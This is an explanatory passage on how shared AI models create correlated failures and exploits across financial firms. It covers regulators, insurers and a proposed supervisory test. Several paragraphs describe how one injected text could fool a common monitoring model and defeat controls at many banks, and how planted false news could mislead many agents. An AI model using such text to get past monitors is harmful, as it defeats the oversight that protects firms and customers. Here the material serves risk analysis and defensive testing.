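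Britain's Treasury designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties from July 13, 2026. On November 17 it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, as Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list. Parliament's Treasury Committee has said the government may need to designate specific AI firms as their use in finance grows, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026).

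Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* lists what regulators can demand from these suppliers:

- tests of how they would cope with severe scenarios
- incident reports, in stages, to regulators and affected firms
- assessments of their own compliance
- reviews by outside experts

These powers could help after a shared exploit, mainly because the supplier would have to warn its customers. But the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* states that oversight covers only the resilience of the services these suppliers provide to financial firms. The regime is mainly designed to deal with disruption, and a model that answers every request on time but recommends the wrong blender isn't disrupted in the usual sense. Financial firms also remain responsible for the risks from their own suppliers, even though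 they can't closely inspect a model they rent.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them against attacks, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and tampering, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. These duties apply to each model separately, so a developer can meet them without finding out whether a successful attack also works on its own customers' agents or on a competitor's model.

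The FSB published its final report on October 15, 2026, with 12 recommended practices. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports that four concern governance and eight cover the management of AI systems from start to finish. The FSB dropped a draft suggestion that firms could treat agents as "synthetic employees" and now warns that agents don't reason like humans. The practices are voluntary. Scottish Financial News' *FSB consults on sound practices for the responsible adoption of AI* notes that when the FSB consulted on them in June, it said it had not developed them for the recent risks from frontier models.

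MSP Advisory's *Response to Consultation* points out that the consultation draft covered trading systems that behave alike because they use common models, but not controls that fail together for the same reason. If ten banks use trading agents from different suppliers but the same model to monitor them, a text that fools the monitor could get past the controls at all ten, and the banks' lists of trading suppliers would not show this shared weakness.

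The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, warns that AI is deepening connections across the financial system "through common technologies and providers". The Bank's Financial Policy Committee also considered what happens when many agents respond to similar information, and found that agents still have a limited role in systemically important functions. Governor Andrew Bailey wrote in September that understanding and testing must come before regulation, according to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*. The International Monetary Fund recommended in October 2024 that supervisors have firms map the data, models and infrastructure they depend on. Such a map would show that two banks rent the same model, but not whether the same exploit works on both.

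### What insurers can see

Insurers have a financial interest in whether failures are independent. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a £100,000 claim. It expects to pay £1 million a year. If the claims are independent, it pays more than £2 million in less than 0.2% of years. If one flaw triggers all the claims together, each year it has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying £100 million. The average is still £1 million a year, but premiums that only cover that average won't keep the insurer solvent in a year when it owes £100 million.

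Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published *The AI Resilience Challenge* on November 23, 2026. According to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026), it distinguishes concentration, where firms depend on the same supplier, from correlation, where different systems fail in the same way because they use similar data, assumptions or decision logic. Teleborsa's *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni* (2026) adds that correlation may show up only gradually, as a pattern of complaints, claims and lawsuits at firms with no obvious link.

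This distinction fits the evidence from injection attacks well, since many of the attacks worked on models from different developers. But the study is based on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, and doesn't measure how often systems fail together or what those failures cost. It shows what people in the industry worry about, and its advice is to map hidden dependencies and test whether the business can continue when an AI system misbehaves.

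The possible total loss from a flaw in a popular model is hard to estimate with existing methods because the flaw, unlike a storm, doesn't have a limited path, according to a Gallagher Re paper described in Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* reports that Martin Eling of St. Gallen considers failures that hit many organisations at once much harder to insure than limited errors with a clear cause. He recommends narrow cover, cautious limits and prices based on scenarios. A shop may not even know whether its policy covers a failure by an outside vendor, since a guide by the insurer Chubb tells buyers to check this.

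### Testing for shared exploits

None of these supervisors or insurers has published a test of whether one exploit works on several firms' agents. They mostly look at shared suppliers, and where they discuss similar behaviour, they rely on interviews, scenarios or simulations. The closest is Project Logos, in which the Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements simulate markets where AI agents manage portfolios. It could show whether agents trade alike. The researchers could also test whether one exploit works on many agents by planting the same false story in every agent's news and counting how many it misleads.

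A supervisor could also test the agents that firms use. It would run a fixed set of attacks on copies of ten banks' agents, with their real prompts, tools and filters, and record which attacks work on which agents. It could then calculate the largest number of banks that one attack can hit, or a measure such as SAR. Repeating the test after each repair would show whether the fix had reached every bank. The banks would have to let the supervisor copy their set-ups, and the supervisor would have to guard the resulting collection of working attacks on the banking system very well.
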